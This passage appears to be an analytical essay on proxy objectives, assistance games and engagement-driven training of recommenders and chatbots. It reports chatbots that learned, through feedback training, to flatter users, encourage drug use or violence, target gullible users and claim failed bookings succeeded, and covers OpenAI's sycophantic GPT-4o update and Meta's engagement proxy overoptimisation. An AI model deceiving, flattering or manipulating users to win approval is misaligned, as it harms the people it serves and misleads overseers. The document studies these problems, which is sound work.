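Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies and their combination. In one, the machine leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, so any rise in a suitable proxy is also a rise in utility. Under this remedy, the feed in the table couldn't move from its starting point, because it has no spare capacity. A feed that started with an absorption of 2.8 and a quality of 6 could raise absorption to 8, which would raise the user's utility from 8.8 to 14. But a real platform would have to hold constant many things that it can't measure.

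The designer could instead revise the proxy regularly, each time including the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. In the table, she would choose absorption until both attributes reached 7.07. YouTube's change from clicks to viewing time was a revision of this kind, though not really a regular one. The method works if the machine lowers an attribute outside the proxy only to raise one in it, changes things slowly compared with how often she checks, and doesn't obstruct her revisions. If the machine might waste resources, she can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately.

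With both remedies, the model reaches the best possible state. At each revision, the proxy covers the attributes that currently give the most and the least benefit for the resources they use, and the machine leaves the other attributes unchanged. To choose these attributes, the designer must know how much the user would gain from a little more of each one, so a platform that infers her interests wrongly would choose the wrong attributes.

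### A machine that shares the user's payoff

Another approach is to give the machine the same payoff as the person and let it learn what that payoff is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world, observe each other's actions and receive identical payoffs. A set of numbers θ determines how much the human values each outcome. Only the human knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. Both gain when the robot understands θ, which gives the human a reason to teach it and the robot a reason to learn.

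In the paper's example, the human makes two items, each a staple or a paper clip, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paper clip at 0.49.

| She makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

If she thought only about her own two items, she would make staples, and the robot would overestimate how much she preferred them. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. People can therefore behave strategically even when the two sides have the same interests, as in Haupt and colleagues' model of a well-meaning platform.

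Much of the benefit disappears if the machine's payoff is engagement rather than the user's own payoff. In Shirali's game, the algorithm may keep playing the distracting singer even after it learns that the listener is working. A machine that shared her payoff would switch to calm music at that point, because calm music is worth 5 to her and the singer is worth 4.

She could then press the button for "not what I want now", enjoy the singer once for 4 − 0.1 = 3.9, and get calm music afterwards. Compared with having calm music from the start, she would lose 1.1 once, whereas if she gave in she would lose 1 at every step. Steering would therefore be worthwhile at any horizon above 1.1 steps. In Shirali's game, the threshold is 3.5 steps with the button and 5 without the button. The machine would also suggest turning the music off if silence suited her better.

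Better knowledge of the user helps a machine that shares her payoff to serve her, but the attention-seeking platform in Hébert and Zhong's model uses perfect knowledge of her preferences to leave her with no net gain.

A user and a recommender that want the same thing can still misunderstand each other. A skipped song could mean "never again" or "not now", and either meaning would work if both sides used it, but they may not agree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem open. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) provides methods for two sides that learn separately. Over T rounds, their total reward is at least 63% of the best joint plan's, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the two sides first agree on a code linking the human's actions to the assistant's responses, the shortfall grows only about as fast as √T. Playing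 10,000 times as many rounds then reduces the average shortfall per round about a hundredfold, instead of tenfold.

The user may also need to know what the machine currently believes about her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that this belief may affect the machine's next action, so it also matters to her choice. But few people could describe what their feed's algorithm believes about them.

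When one machine serves many people, they may compete to influence it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people choose among options and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Each person may have a reason to mislead the robot by choosing an option that is worse for her, but she then has to live with that option. The paper examines how far this discourages her from misleading the robot.

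Computation also used to be a serious obstacle, and earlier studies mostly used small grid worlds with roughly ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the method to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

Assistance games mainly correct the machine's objective. The machine still has to infer θ from behaviour, which is hard when some of that behaviour is impulsive. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human trying to teach did best when the robot modelled her as fairly but not perfectly rational. The definition of an assistance game also keeps θ fixed, so it can't represent the guitarist whose ambitions depend on what he watches.

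### Approval in place of viewing time

Shirali's algorithm could also be a chatbot, where the items are different ways of responding and the quantity it maximises is the user's approval. Shirali's example is a chatbot that charges for each call. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer wants a quick answer. A therapy chatbot may keep people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress.

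Approval usually affects a chatbot's replies through training. A language model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The scores may come from a second model that predicts which of two replies people would prefer or whether a user would press thumbs-up. Companies can also train the chatbot on signs that people will continue the conversation or return.

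Suppose people ask a chatbot for comments on their business plans. They give flattering replies a thumbs-up 60% of the time and candid ones 40%, although the candid replies would save them more money. Training on thumbs-ups then favours flattery, as maximising listening time favoured the singer. A thumbs-up is more deliberate than continuing to listen, but people give it before they have tried the advice. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, argues that ratings of single sessions favour immediate emotional relief for this reason, while developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes.

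### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far training on user feedback could change a chatbot's behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, as the chatbot, and other language models as the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those the simulated users had given a thumbs-up and fewer like those given a thumbs-down.

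| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Travel and other bookings | Not hearing about an error | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Advice about a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse extreme views |

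The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking result doesn't depend on users being impulsive. They couldn't see that the booking had failed, so someone with perfect self-control could have made the same mistake.

In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. Their descriptions hinted that they were gullible, but the model also learned to target them without that hint. An average satisfaction score would hardly reveal such a problem.

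Of the two main remedies tested, adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking experiment the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, often showed no change after training on feedback.

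Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected harm, and they acknowledge that the setting about risky actions is unrealistic. They didn't test real users, and their models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters. The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn to exploit flawed feedback, but they don't show how often real people give such feedback. Companies also combine user feedback with other training signals, which can limit its effect.

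### What OpenAI's ratings missed

OpenAI has described what happened when those other signals became too weak. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards. The company believes that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory and use of recent data, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Most automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later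 called this the wrong decision.

This was an early assessment by the company itself, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. But it shows that users' approval didn't reveal a problem that OpenAI considered serious enough to reverse the release. By its own account, OpenAI was more like the mistaken host at the party than a platform that knowingly acts against its users' interests. It has since promised to let testers' concerns block a release even when the measurements look good.

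### What the 2026 studies add

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's detailed account of training chatbots for engagement. It covers 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much they used them.

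Version 12 was the exception. The main scoring model, which Meta had trained on annotators' judgements of which replies were more engaging, rated its replies higher 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users. Yet the amount of use fell by 2.9%, although the trial may have been too small to establish a decline. Meta had optimised the model's scores, a proxy for engagement, until they stopped predicting it. Meta now treats win rates above 65% as a warning sign.

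Meta also decided against using thumbs-ups as a direct training reward. People often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer instead of giving it to a useful clarifying question, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups favoured wordy answers over questions. They also tended to give one at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so rewarding thumbs-ups would have encouraged flattery. Meta used predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversation only to help choose training examples. All the reported gains concern engagement or the quality of replies, so they don't show whether users were better off.

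*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on welfare. It randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were asked to discuss personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Compared with people who had the neutral chatbot, those with the sycophantic one felt more understood by it and found the conversations more helpful, but they were less satisfied with their social lives outside the study (an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

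The difference is small, and the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory before the study began. They found no difference in emotional well-being or in time spent with other people. They also instructed a model to be sycophantic instead of training it on approval, and chose topics where uncritical support could do harm. The experiment is evidence that people can rate a chatbot highly while it makes one part of their lives slightly worse, but it doesn't show that they were worse off overall.

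In a separate experiment by the same team, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those people said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants compared all three versions before choosing, so impulse doesn't easily explain their choice. They may have known what they liked, but they had no way to foresee an effect that takes weeks to appear. Letting users choose a style therefore wouldn't necessarily protect them.

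Evidence on longer use is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users, but only 439 responded again about a year later. They adjusted for dropout, but the study was observational, and already unhappy people may be more likely to keep using a companion. In either case, a company that judged the service by retention would count those users as successes.

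### Where a chatbot differs from a feed

A chatbot user can ask for what she wants. Typing "Be blunt, and tell me if the plan is bad" takes a few seconds and conveys far more than skipping a song. If the chatbot follows the instruction, even a user who never thinks beyond the next reply can steer it, so Shirali's critical horizon doesn't apply. Following instructions also needn't conflict with engagement. Across Meta's early versions, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, while engagement generally rose.

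Telling a chatbot what they want helps users only if training has rewarded the model for following such instructions, and only with problems they can recognise. Nobody would think to ask a chatbot to stop lying about a booking that appears to have succeeded. Users can also ask for flattery, or leave out something important, as some people did when they described their ideal feeds for Popowski and colleagues.

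Ratings are a much weaker way to steer. In Shirali's game the algorithm responds to the user within a session, whereas a thumbs-down usually affects a chatbot only through later training on many people's ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. However patient a user was, her ratings would make almost no difference to a model trained on feedback from so many people. A chatbot's memory of her could give her more influence, but it could also help the chatbot learn what kind of flattery she likes.

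The financial incentive depends on how the company charges. Charging for each call rewards longer use, as in Shirali's example, and so does advertising. A flat subscription may do the opposite. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent. If flattery leads her to request 500 more replies, the company spends $5 more without earning more. It still wants her to renew, and good answers are one reason she might. But if she renews because the chatbot makes her feel understood, retention will reward flattery just as a thumbs-up does, even though each extra conversation costs the company money.
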